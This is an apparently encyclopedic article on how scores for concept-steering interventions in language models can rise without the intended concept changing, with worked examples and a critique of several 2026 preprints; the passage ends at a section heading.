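# Metric gaming in concept-steering interventions on neural networks

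## What steering changes and how its success is scored

Concept steering edits a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, so that the output shows more or less of a chosen concept, such as honesty, a topic or a bias. Researchers judge the edit by a score, such as the share of questions on which the model picks a certain answer. Metric gaming is a change in that score, intended or not, without the corresponding change in the concept. Most of the evidence concerns small language models with open weights, and much of it comes from preprints.

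The usual form of the method, activation steering, adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. It is part of a wider approach called activation engineering or representation engineering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that activation steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds little computation at run time.

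### From tokens to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), says models typically have 12 to 96 or more layers. The vectors that the layers produce for a given input are called activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

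Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). If a researcher adds another vector at layer 20, it is carried to the later layers too, unless one of them cancels it. The individual entries of the stream have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. For this reason, researchers look for a concept in a direction through the space. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

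After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits *u* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Candidates with equal logits are equally likely, and with only two candidates, one whose logit is higher by 2 gets a probability of 0.88. The model picks or samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so changing one token changes the input for every later one.

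### Building the vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *v* is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is the number that multiplies *v* before the addition. At α = 0 the model runs normally. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

The commonest recipe for *v* is a difference of means. The researcher runs one set of prompts that show the concept and another set that do not, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

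v = mean(h over prompts with the concept) − mean(h over prompts without it)

Suppose the concept is politeness and the activations have only two entries, the first rising with politeness and the second with sentence length. Real models have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, and both the numbers and the known meanings here are invented for illustration. Two polite prompts give (3, 2) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 3). Two blunt prompts give (1, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the blunt mean from the polite mean gives v = (2, 1). The 2 reflects politeness, but the 1 is there because the polite examples happened to be longer, and subtraction cannot separate the two effects.

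Suppose a new prompt gives h = (2, 3). Steering changes the activation to (4, 4) at α = 1 and to (6, 5) at α = 2. For simplicity, we assume this is the last layer and there are only two possible next tokens, "please" and "now". The logit for "please" equals the activation's first entry, and the logit for "now" is always 2. Without steering, both logits are 2, so "please" has probability 0.50. This rises to 0.88 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 2.

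The vector also depends on the second set of prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish a contrastive set, whose prompts express the opposite of the concept, from a random set, whose prompts lack the concept. Polite minus rude is a different vector from polite minus random, although a paper may call both "politeness".

There are three other main sources of vectors:

- **A trained probe.** The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether the concept is present, and uses the classifier's weights as *v*.
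- **A sparse-autoencoder feature.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary; the researcher picks a direction that seems to match the concept, then adds it or holds its weight at a chosen value ("clamping").
- **Direct optimisation.** A training procedure adjusts *v* itself until the steered model gives high probability to example responses that show the concept.

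Probes, sparse autoencoders and direct optimisation can each produce a direction that fails to match the intended concept, for different reasons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a probe can predict a property that the model's computation does not use. A sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels to reconstruct activations accurately using few active directions, so a feature's name is an interpretation that someone attaches afterwards. Direct optimisation favours whatever direction scores well on its training objective.

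### From the vector to the score

Most of the literature has been about constructing steering vectors, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that it has left open how to evaluate them for reliable use. The vector changes an activation, which changes the output. An evaluator then examines the output, and the researcher combines the evaluator's verdicts into a published score. Any of these steps can make the score a poor measure of the intended concept.

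The vector may contain something besides the concept, like sentence length in the example above. Steering may also push the activation outside the range the model produces on its own. At α = 2 the first entry was 6, higher than in any of the four prompts that produced the vector. Even a vector that gives the desired behaviour need not recreate an activation that the model naturally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) treats this as a question to test by experiment, since interventions with the same effect on behaviour can have different effects on the model's internal computation. The edit may simply raise the logit of one answer label, whatever the question. The evaluator may credit text that talks about the concept without expressing it. An average score may also rise because a minority of prompts had large gains, even though scores on others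 fell.

How easily this happens depends on the target score, the measurement that decides whether the intended concept changed. Five kinds are common.

| Target score | What it records | What can move it while the concept stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Probability or logit lead of the answer that fits the concept, such as "A" over "B" | A general preference for one label |
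| Keyword count | How often words from a list appear in the output | Repetition of the listed words |
| Classifier | Verdict of a separate model trained to recognise the concept in text | Surface features that accompanied the concept in the classifier's training data |
| LLM judge | Rating by a language model against a written rubric | Text that names or announces the concept |
| Internal projection | How far the activation extends along a chosen direction | The added vector itself |

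In the politeness example, a count of the word "please" would show a large success at α = 1. But a rude demand with "please" in it is still rude, and the count doesn't distinguish it from a polite request. An LLM judge can in principle, because it rates the whole response. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to score each response 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or clear expression of the concept.

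Internal projection needs the most care. The projection of *h* on *v* is their dot product divided by the length of *v*. For h = (2, 3) and v = (2, 1), it is 7/2.24, or 3.13. Steering at α = 1 raises it to 12/2.24, or 5.37. The increase of 2.24 is the length of *v*, and would be the same for any prompt, any model and any vector of that length. Projection measured at the edited layer and along the same direction therefore only shows that *v* was added. It becomes informative at a later layer, or along a direction the researcher derived independently.

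Papers that report the effect of steering strength have often measured it in different ways, and a vector can do well on one measure and badly on another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list earlier studies that tracked the probability of individual next tokens, the probability of a target behaviour, the probability that a concept is present, and the logit difference between tokens associated with the concept and those associated with its opposite.

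### What counts as metric gaming

Metric gaming occurs when a target score moves but the intended concept does not move correspondingly. If a vector changes neither, the steering has failed, and the score correctly shows this. If a vector makes a model more polite but also worse at arithmetic, the steering has succeeded with a side effect. The researcher should report the side effect, but it is not a flaw in the politeness score. Gaming can also be partial. If a score rises by 30 points and a better measurement shows that 10 of them come from the concept, the other 20 are gaming.

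No one can observe politeness or honesty directly, so a claim of gaming always depends on a second measurement, such as human readers' judgments, a differently worded test, or the same question with the answer labels swapped. The second measurement can also be wrong, so the claim is strongest when the two measurements have different weaknesses.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In steering, three things put pressure on the measure.

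Optimisation is the most direct route to metric gaming. A procedure that adjusts the steering vector *v* to raise a score will use any direction that raises it. If forcing a label is easier than shifting the concept, the procedure will produce a vector that forces the label, even if no one intended this.

A difference-of-means vector involves no such training, but the researcher still has to choose α. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), researchers often use a grid search, generating full responses at many strengths and looking for one that works. If they use the same score to pick the strength and to report results, the score has become a target. For each method, Yang and colleagues choose the strength with the highest average of a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency on their full set of English evaluation prompts. They acknowledge that this "may introduce some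 optimism", and then hold the strength fixed for their tests in other languages and with less training data. Noise alone makes the optimism appreciable. If twenty settings have the same true effect and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed error, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value.

Researchers can also report only favorable layers, concepts, models or sample outputs, just as they can report only favorable steering strengths. They may disclose this selection. Shi and colleagues note that the well-known demonstrations of clamped features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model were selected successes, and that the researchers had tuned the strengths by hand. Such examples show that a feature can have a striking effect, but they provide little evidence of how often features do.

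### Measures of disturbance

Steering disturbs the model even when it works, so readers need to know how much disturbance came with a higher target score. Perplexity and KL divergence are the usual measures.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model assigns probability P, it is P to the power −1/n, the formula in the study notes *N-Grams and Language Models*. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers compute an unsteered model's perplexity on the steered output as a stand-in for fluency, or the steered model's perplexity on ordinary human text to see how much of its general ability to predict language survives. A phrase that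 repeats without end can have low perplexity without being fluent, because it is easy to predict. A rise in the steered model's perplexity may also reflect the intended change rather than lost ability, since a model steered away from insults should predict insulting text less well than before.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For a steered distribution P and an unsteered distribution Q it is

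KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

In the politeness example, Q gave "please" and "now" 0.50 each, and P at α = 1 gave them 0.88 and 0.12. The divergence is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.50) = 0.497 − 0.171, or about 0.33. Swapping P and Q gives 0.43, so a paper has to state which direction it used. For a real model, researchers compute the divergence at each token position, with the same preceding text for both versions, and average the results. The divergence measures the size of the change but not its merit. Any edit that changes the output distribution has a divergence above zero, so the useful comparison is between edits that achieve the same target score at different divergences.

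Distribution shift is how far steering moves the model's activations or output probabilities from their unsteered distribution. KL divergence is one measure of it. Prompt shift is a change from the prompts used to build or tune the edit to prompts unlike them, though papers may describe either kind of shift as "out of distribution". Researchers measure distribution shift by running the same prompt with and without the edit, and they test under prompt shift by applying the same edit to new prompts. Yang and colleagues, for example, switch from English instructions to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. A vector can disturb the model very little and still stop working on new prompts, or disturb it heavily on old and new prompts alike.

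Any sufficiently large addition to the activations will change the output, and some target scores respond to that alone. Researchers therefore run a random-vector control, repeating the experiment with a vector of the same length that does not carry the concept. One way to make this vector is to draw random numbers and rescale them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the result is almost perpendicular to *v*. Yang and colleagues instead assign the training examples to the two groups at random and compute the difference of means. This keeps the same examples but removes the label information, though the resulting vector can be too short to serve as a control. In the politeness example, grouping (3, 2) with (3, 3) and (5, 4) with (1, 1) gives two identical means, so the vector is zero and adding it changes nothing. Testing several random vectors also gives a better idea of the effects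 chance can produce than testing only one.

If random vectors raise the target score as much as *v* does, the increase comes from disturbing the network, whatever the direction. If *v* does clearly better, its direction matters, but it may not represent the intended concept. A vector for long sentences or the letter A would also beat random vectors on a test that happened to reward that feature.

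## Vectors that shift answer preferences instead of the concept

Many steering experiments score a model on questions with two permitted answers, such as "A" and "B" or "yes" and "no". A vector can raise the score by making one answer more likely on every question. If that answer is right for most of the questions, accuracy goes up even though the model is no better at telling which questions call for which answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives the most detailed example, though parts of the preprint contradict each other.

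### Contradiction blindness in a small Llama model

Yuan and Vlachos use a natural language inference task, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true or "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false. They generated the questions from templates and from relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions fall into four rule families, shown here with the unsteered accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters.

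| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob, and Bob than Charlie | Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob, and Bob is next to Charlie | Alice is next to Charlie | Contradiction | 0% |

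The model answered "entailment" almost every time. It still scored 69.6% overall, because "entailment" was the right answer to 11,427 of the 16,384 questions.

The label in the last row is disputable. France borders Germany, Germany borders Belgium, and France borders Belgium, so a premise of this form does not rule out the hypothesis. Other versions of the task have a third answer, "neutral", for such cases, but this benchmark omits it. The model's "failure" on the 2,088 questions in that family is therefore partly a result of the benchmark's labeling convention.

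Yuan and Vlachos tested 18 models on a larger set and found that 12 recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Five of those 12 got less than 5% of all questions right. Because the test has only two possible answers, such low scores suggest that these five models mostly failed to give a readable answer, which is a different problem from failing to recognise contradictions.

Yuan and Vlachos built the steering vector by taking a difference of means at layer 13 of the Llama model's 16 layers. According to an appendix, one group held 100 contradiction questions that the model answered correctly with worked examples in the prompt, and the other held 100 that it got wrong. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at strength α = 1.5 to the tokens the model generated.

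Yuan and Vlachos first added the vector only on questions from the two failing families, which they call gating. Accuracy rose to 100% on those families and did not change on the other two, where the vector was not added. But every question in a family has the same correct answer, so selecting questions by family also selects them by answer. Any edit that makes the model write "contradiction" would score 100% on the gated questions. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge that the gated version is a best case, which no one could deploy without a classifier to recognise the failing questions.

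They then removed the gate and applied the same vector to 500 entailment questions. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and wrong "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. In five new samples of 500, accuracy after steering stayed within about one percentage point of 40.4%.

### The Cross-Rule Transfer test

Yuan and Vlachos turn this experiment into a general procedure, Cross-Rule Transfer, with four steps:

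1. Run the unsteered model on every rule family and keep the families it already handles, by default those with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Apply the steering vector to every question in those families, without a gate.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, count the wrong answers that carry the vector's target label, and check the change for statistical significance with McNemar's test, which compares right and wrong answers to the same questions before and after.
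4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the edit as a repair of the model's reasoning. If accuracy falls significantly and most of the errors carry the target label, classify it as a label override.

The procedure depends on the old and new rules having the same answer labels. Researchers often check for side effects on unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions. A bias towards the word "contradiction" doesn't hurt performance on those tasks, because the word is never a candidate answer. Testing the failing rule with new names or wording doesn't expose the bias either. "Contradiction" is still the right answer to every question, so the bias looks like good generalisation.

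The fourth step's criterion for a "repair" verdict is too weak on its own. A vector of zeros would pass, because it would leave accuracy on the old rules at 99.6%. A pass is therefore evidence of repair only if the same vector, at the same strength and without a gate, also fixes the failing rules.

Yuan and Vlachos report similar collapses in other conditions. When they replaced the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations (the direction in which the activations vary most), accuracy on the entailment questions fell to 44.2%. A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI, a standard inference dataset of ordinary English sentences, cut accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI questions that the model had handled well.

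The same bias looked like an improvement in Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct. Before steering, this model answered "contradiction" too often. Its vector pushed it towards "entailment", so its accuracy on 500 entailment questions rose from 45.2% to 74.2%. Yuan and Vlachos do not count this as a valid test because the model started far below the 95% threshold. Without the threshold, a researcher could have mistaken the rise for evidence that a repaired skill had transferred.

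### How a vector becomes a constant bias

Let *h* be the final activation, W_U the unembedding matrix and *b* any fixed output bias. The logits are

hW_U + b

and adding αv to the activation changes them to

hW_U + b + αvW_U

The added term, αvW_U, does not depend on *h*, so it is the same for every question. The vector's direct effect is to add a fixed number to each token's logit.

Write w_c and w_e for the columns of W_U that produce the logits of "contradiction" and "entailment", and *m* for the lead that "entailment" has before steering. After steering, the lead is

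m − β, where β = αv·(w_c − w_e)

The model answers "contradiction" whenever *m* is smaller than β. If β is 3, the answer changes on a question with a lead of 2 but not on one with a lead of 5, regardless of the questions' content. On this account, the drop to 40.4% means that about 60% of the entailment questions had leads smaller than the shift. If *v* were perpendicular to w_c − w_e, β would be zero and the vector would have no direct effect on the choice.

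A difference of means can easily pick up this direction. The model was about to write "contradiction" in the group it answered correctly and "entailment" in the other group, so subtracting one group's average from the other's keeps that difference.

The derivation omits the three layers between layer 13, where the vector is added, and the unembedding. These layers respond nonlinearly to the altered stream, in ways that can depend on the question, so the vector's total effect may differ from its direct effect. The derivation also omits the final normalisation, in which Llama models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size r(h). If M is the lead before this division, with the layer's fixed scaling weights folded into W_U, steering changes the lead from M/r(h) to (M − β)/r(h + αv). Which label has the higher logit still depends only on whether M is larger than β, but the shift in the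 logits now varies between questions.

The cosine similarity between *v* and w_c − w_e would be near 1 if the vector were almost purely a label preference. Yuan and Vlachos recommend that others check this, but leave the check on their own vector to future work. One of their tables rates the alignment as "high" for three pairs of labels without giving a number. The evidence for a constant bias in their model therefore comes from the model's behaviour.

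The logit lens projects a vector through the unembedding to list the tokens that the vector would promote. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses it to forecast results before any steering is done. Across five models, the rank correlation between the logit-lens measure and how steerable a concept was ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. According to the paper's explanation, the steering direction must give high weight to the target token when projected through the unembedding. If the target score is the probability of that token, a vector that passes this forecast may succeed because of the kind of bias derived above.

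The answer format used in training can also affect the vector. *Label-free steering* (2026) examines vectors trained to improve performance on mathematics and visual reasoning. For a vector trained with answers in a LaTeX box, the logit lens at the final layer returned digits, multiple-choice letters and a backslash, which are characters that such answers contain. Vectors trained with other formats promoted connecting words or negations. The top token for the boxed-answer vector was the digit 0, with a cosine of only 0.24, so most of the vector lay in other directions.

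Even when a vector favors one answer, part of the gain it produces may be real. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies how models report concepts that researchers have injected into their activations, found a general "YES" direction in a trained vector. It interprets the vector as mainly making the model more assertive, so that the model gives accurate reports it would otherwise withhold. To distinguish this effect from a bias toward answering "yes", researchers need trials with no injected concept, where "yes" is wrong.

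### Comparing the vector with a plain logit bias

If a steering vector acts as a constant bias, adding the constant directly should give the same results. Yuan and Vlachos call this baseline direct logit biasing. They left the activations alone and added 3.0 to the logit of the target label, a value chosen to match the shift the vector produced. With a gate, this also scored 100%. Without one, it scored 68.3% on the full question set, the same as the ungated vector at α = 1.5. The ungated bias turned 5,196 right answers into wrong ones. These are 31.7% of the 16,384 questions and account for every error, so the bias got all the contradictions right and got only entailment questions wrong.

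They also ran both methods on 100 questions from each of three other benchmarks: CLUTRR (family relations), SpartQA (positions of objects) and ProntoQA (chains of deduction). The accuracies were identical, but the Llama results show that this match is less impressive than it looks.

| Benchmark | Unsteered Llama | Steering vector | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA | 71% | 29% | 29% |
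| ProntoQA | 54% | 46% | 46% |

The model answered "entailment" to everything before steering and "contradiction" to everything afterwards, so each new accuracy is 100% minus the old one. Any two edits strong enough to force the label would agree perfectly here, even if they worked in different ways inside the model. A pilot run with random sampling is somewhat better evidence, because the two methods' outputs still agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement). In the CLUTRR row, 50 answers went from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, so accuracy did not change even though many answers did.

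A constant bias can also raise scores outside two-answer tests. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trains a single set of logit adjustments by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, then applies it at every token without changing the activations. Accuracy rose slightly but consistently. The adjustments favoured digits, mathematical delimiters, typical opening phrases of a solution and stopping decisively, and discouraged restating the question. These habits help a model reach a readable answer without improving its mathematics. A steering vector that beats only the unsteered model on such a benchmark may be doing no more than encouraging these habits, so the logit-bias baseline belongs in those comparisons too.

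### Where in the response the vector acts

The prompts in the contradiction experiment ask for step-by-step reasoning followed by a label. In a pilot, Yuan and Vlachos got the full recovery when they added the vector only at the label, and none when they added it to all the reasoning tokens but not the label.

The vector therefore did not work by improving the written reasoning. The 298 false contradictions at α = 1.5 are also evidence against the view that the model had already detected the contradiction internally and only needed help reporting it, a view that would justify editing at the label. Such help shouldn't make the model report contradictions where there are none.

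In another control, they assigned the "success" and "failure" labels to the examples at random before taking the difference of means. The resulting vector still flipped every answer on a set containing only contradictions, again scoring 100%. Random vectors of the same length and vectors perpendicular to the original had no effect. So the direction clearly matters, but a vector can have that direction without containing any information about which answers were right.

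Their explanation is that success and label were almost perfectly linked in the original groups. But shuffling should break that link and leave two nearly equal averages. The small difference that remains could still lie mostly along the axis where the activations vary most. If the examples differ mainly in the label the model is about to write, that is the label axis, and scaling the difference to length 1 makes it as strong as the original vector. Its sign would be random, so roughly half of all shuffles should push towards "entailment" instead. Repeating the shuffle many times would test this.

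The explanation is harder to assess because the preprint describes the groups in two different ways. In the appendix, both groups consist of contradiction questions. In the discussion of shuffling, the successes are almost all entailment questions and the failures are almost all contradictions. If the second description is correct, the unsteered model was about to write "entailment" in both groups, and the difference of means would mostly reflect the type of question.

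Two further controls are less informative. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% and turned 3,465 right answers wrong, so the edit was weaker and less specific far from the output. Yuan and Vlachos also used a fitted linear map to transfer the Llama vector to Qwen's activations, where accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%. They interpret this as evidence that the two models represent the labels similarly, but the result might be the same if the models represented contradiction itself similarly.

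Without steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B rarely answered in the required format, and scored 0% on CLUTRR and SpartQA and 6% on ProntoQA. With steering it scored 100%, 100% and 94%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the model to output a label that happened to be correct. This can't fully explain the CLUTRR result, because they record a mixture of labels after steering. A single forced label would get about half of a balanced set right, so scoring 100% with mixed labels means that the model distinguished the two kinds of question. The vector more probably allowed an existing ability to show in the model's answers. The rise from 0% to 100% would still be a poor measure of improved reasoning, since the initial score mostly reflected formatting.

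### The strength sweep

The paper's most serious weakness is that its claims about steering strength don't match its table of results for the ungated vector. According to the main text, accuracy on the entailment rules falls steadily as α grows, strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to fix the contradictions, and no intermediate strength fixes them without ruining the entailments.

| α | Source questions | CLUTRR |
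|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 68.3% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 68.3% | 50% |

The unsteered accuracy of 69.6% was measured on a mixture of entailments and contradictions. A score of 100% on the same mixture means that the vector fixed every contradiction and spoiled no entailment. The table reports this score for the ungated vector at three strengths, although the text rules out such a result. An appendix says the perfect scores come from contradiction questions only, but in that case the unsteered score should have been 0%.

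A constant bias β toward "contradiction" could in principle produce these numbers. The model answers "contradiction" when the entailment lead is below β, so a single threshold can separate the two kinds of question perfectly if every contradiction has a smaller lead than every entailment. In that case, the model would already distinguish the two internally, but with its threshold in the wrong place. The vector would usefully correct that threshold by adding a label bias, and the audit at α = 1.5 would have measured the effect of pushing the threshold too far.

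The numbers are odd even on that reading. Accuracy is perfect from α = 0.25 to 1.0, collapses at 1.5 and is the same at 2.0, although a larger bias should flip more answers. The perfect scores may come from gated runs, in which they are automatic. Yuan and Vlachos say they chose α = 1.5 from a sweep, yet it is the lowest strength in the table at which the ungated vector fails. The fall to 40.4% is good evidence that this vector overrides labels at α = 1.5. Its effect at lower strengths is unclear, and Cross-Rule Transfer results at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 would resolve this.

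### Steerability bias towards positions and tokens

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports answer preferences in steering vectors even though the experiments were designed to remove them. The team used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat to build difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of which test for a trait such as short-sightedness about rewards. Each prompt offered two options, labelled A and B, and in some datasets the options themselves were "Yes" and "No". The team randomised which label went with the trait so that the vector would not simply capture the difference between A and B.

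Their target score is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They measured it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability, which is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the trait answer less likely. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. In a dataset on whether a model accepts correction, the vector worked better when the trait answer was B, and in one on self-awareness it worked better when the trait answer was A. Vectors also tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No". They call this steerability bias.

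Averaging over questions can hide a vector's effect on label preference. In an invented example, each unit of steering strength adds 0.5 to the trait answer's lead because of the concept, and 2 to the lead of A over B because of the label. The trait answer's lead then changes by 2.5 per unit when that answer is A and by −1.5 when it is B. Over a balanced dataset the average is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though steering lowers the trait answer's lead on half the questions. If the trait answer were always A, the average would be 2.5, and four-fifths of it would come from the label.

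Randomising the labels keeps the average unbiased in this example, but the individual slopes still depend on the label. Tan and colleagues point out that recalibrating the model's outputs doesn't fix this, because calibration corrects a model's standing preference for, say, option A, whereas steerability bias concerns how far the vector moves that preference. Reporting results separately for each label reveals the bias. Labels are only one of several causes of the variation in slopes. They explained much of it in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

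A preference for an answer letter may go undetected even when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues tested their vectors with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that steered well without the instructions also tended to steer well with them (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). But the questions kept the same two-option format, so a letter preference could have carried over along with the concept.

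The inconsistency does not seem limited to one type of prompt. A 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from seven types. All seven had an average effect in the intended direction, but the effect of each varied greatly between questions and was often reversed on individual ones.

### Vectors that favour whatever the model already prefers

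A vector can also track a preference for the content of an answer, and swapping the labels won't remove that preference. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many vectors for correctness, safety and bias represent this kind of preference.

Their central quantity is answer mass, the total probability of all the responses that lead to a given answer. The set of those responses is the "answer basin". If a model can reach the answer 42 only through three solutions, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the answer mass of 42 is 0.40. For multiple-choice questions, the team estimates mass from the logits of the option letters. They repeat the question with the options in different orders and average the estimates, which largely cancels any preference for a particular letter.

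According to the hypothesis, directions that researchers label "correctness" or "safety" are organised by answer mass. On questions the model usually gets right, correct answers also have more mass, and a contrast between correct and incorrect answers cannot distinguish the two properties. Yu and colleagues add a prediction for steering. Let G(a) be the logarithm of answer *a*'s mass after steering divided by its mass before. For two answers *a* and *b*, the log odds change as follows:

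log odds after = log odds before + G(a) − G(b)

Positive steering along a mass direction should give the larger G to whichever answer started with more mass. Suppose the masses are 0.70 and 0.30, which gives log odds of 0.85. If steering adds 0.40 to the log odds, the masses become 0.78 and 0.22. Whether this helps or does harm depends on whether the first answer is correct.

To test this, the team built one vector for each of two datasets, BBQ (questions about social bias) and SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety), by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from that for correct ones. They then applied each vector, unchanged, to two groups of new questions. In the "aligned" group, the correct answer had more probability mass before steering, and in the "conflict" group, the wrong answer did. Each group had 100 questions for BBQ and 300 for SafetyBench, and steering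 strengths ranged from 0 to 0.10. On both datasets, the same vector favoured the correct answer on aligned questions but the wrong answer on conflict questions.

If the prediction held exactly, steering on two-answer questions would only widen the lead of the answer the model already prefers, so accuracy would not change. Scores based on probability could still improve. Suppose 80 questions out of 100 are aligned and 20 are in conflict, and steering widens the lead by 0.40 in log odds each time. The correct answer's log odds then rise by 0.24 on average. Reporting this average could make a vector appear to improve truthfulness even though it corrected no answers and made the model more confident in its mistakes.

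The steering reversal comes from a single four-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-4B-PT. The design is also limited because the team built both vectors entirely from aligned questions, where the correct answer always had more mass. The experiment shows that vectors built this way follow mass when mass and correctness conflict. A vector built from an even mixture of aligned and conflict questions might behave differently, and would be a fairer test of whether a usable correctness direction exists.

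Yu and colleagues compared the directions of vectors built from aligned questions and conflict questions, in a Qwen model and the same Gemma model. If both vectors represented correctness, they should point roughly the same way, but in a two-dimensional projection they pointed in nearly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues fitted the projection to the same two sets of examples, so it would tend to pick out an axis on which the sets differ.

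Linear probes on four models give the hypothesis broader support. The team trained some probes only to tell which of two wrong answers had more mass, yet these probes could pick out correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, they chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token. The effect was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with free-form solutions. A correctness probe trained on aligned examples picked a correct solution for 78.7% of problems, and one trained on conflict examples did so for 70.7%, a difference of 15 problems out of 188.

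Cross-Rule Transfer would not detect a vector that reinforces whichever answer the model already assigns the most probability. On questions the model already answers correctly, that is the correct answer, so accuracy would stay above 95%. To detect such a vector, a researcher has to test it on questions the model gets wrong and report those results separately.

### Directions for correct reasoning

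The contradiction and answer-mass experiments leave open whether some other direction would make a model's reasoning more correct. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched for one in a model small enough to examine almost exhaustively. They trained a model with three million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step, can go back to an earlier state, and ends with an expression that should equal the target. It solves about 71% of problems.

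In the game, a program can check exactly whether the model is on the right track by testing whether the target is still reachable from the current state. Linear probes on the activations could also predict whether the final expression would be correct. By the end of a solution, they reached an AUROC of about 0.94, meaning they would score a randomly chosen successful solution higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 94% of the time.

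The team built steering vectors from probe weights, from differences of means and by direct optimisation, and compared the model's performance on 256 problems with and without each edit. Steering with these vectors did not make the model more successful.

| Vector | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +2 |
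| Probe, all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 | −4 |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. If each changed answer were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur about 73% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 3 to 7 about 34% of the time. Steering at more points in the solution changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse. The team can't rule out a benefit of a percentage point or two with samples of this size. A three-million-parameter model trained on one game may also differ from a large language model. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which steering a specific habit, such as excessive reflection, improved the accuracy of larger models.

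Of the three vectors, the directly optimised one comes closest to being tuned on its own target score. It was trained to raise the probability of a correct final expression, given steps that the model had already written without steering. When the model had to write a new solution from the start, the vector brought no reliable gain. A researcher who reported only the training objective would have missed this, because the model does not have to find the solution when the steps are already written.

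## Text that satisfies the judge without expressing the concept

Free text has no fixed answer label for a steering vector to force. Researchers usually ask an LLM judge whether the concept is present, or count words associated with it. Both measures respond to vocabulary, and a vector can make the model use a concept's vocabulary in text that few readers would say expresses the concept.

### How AxBench scores free text

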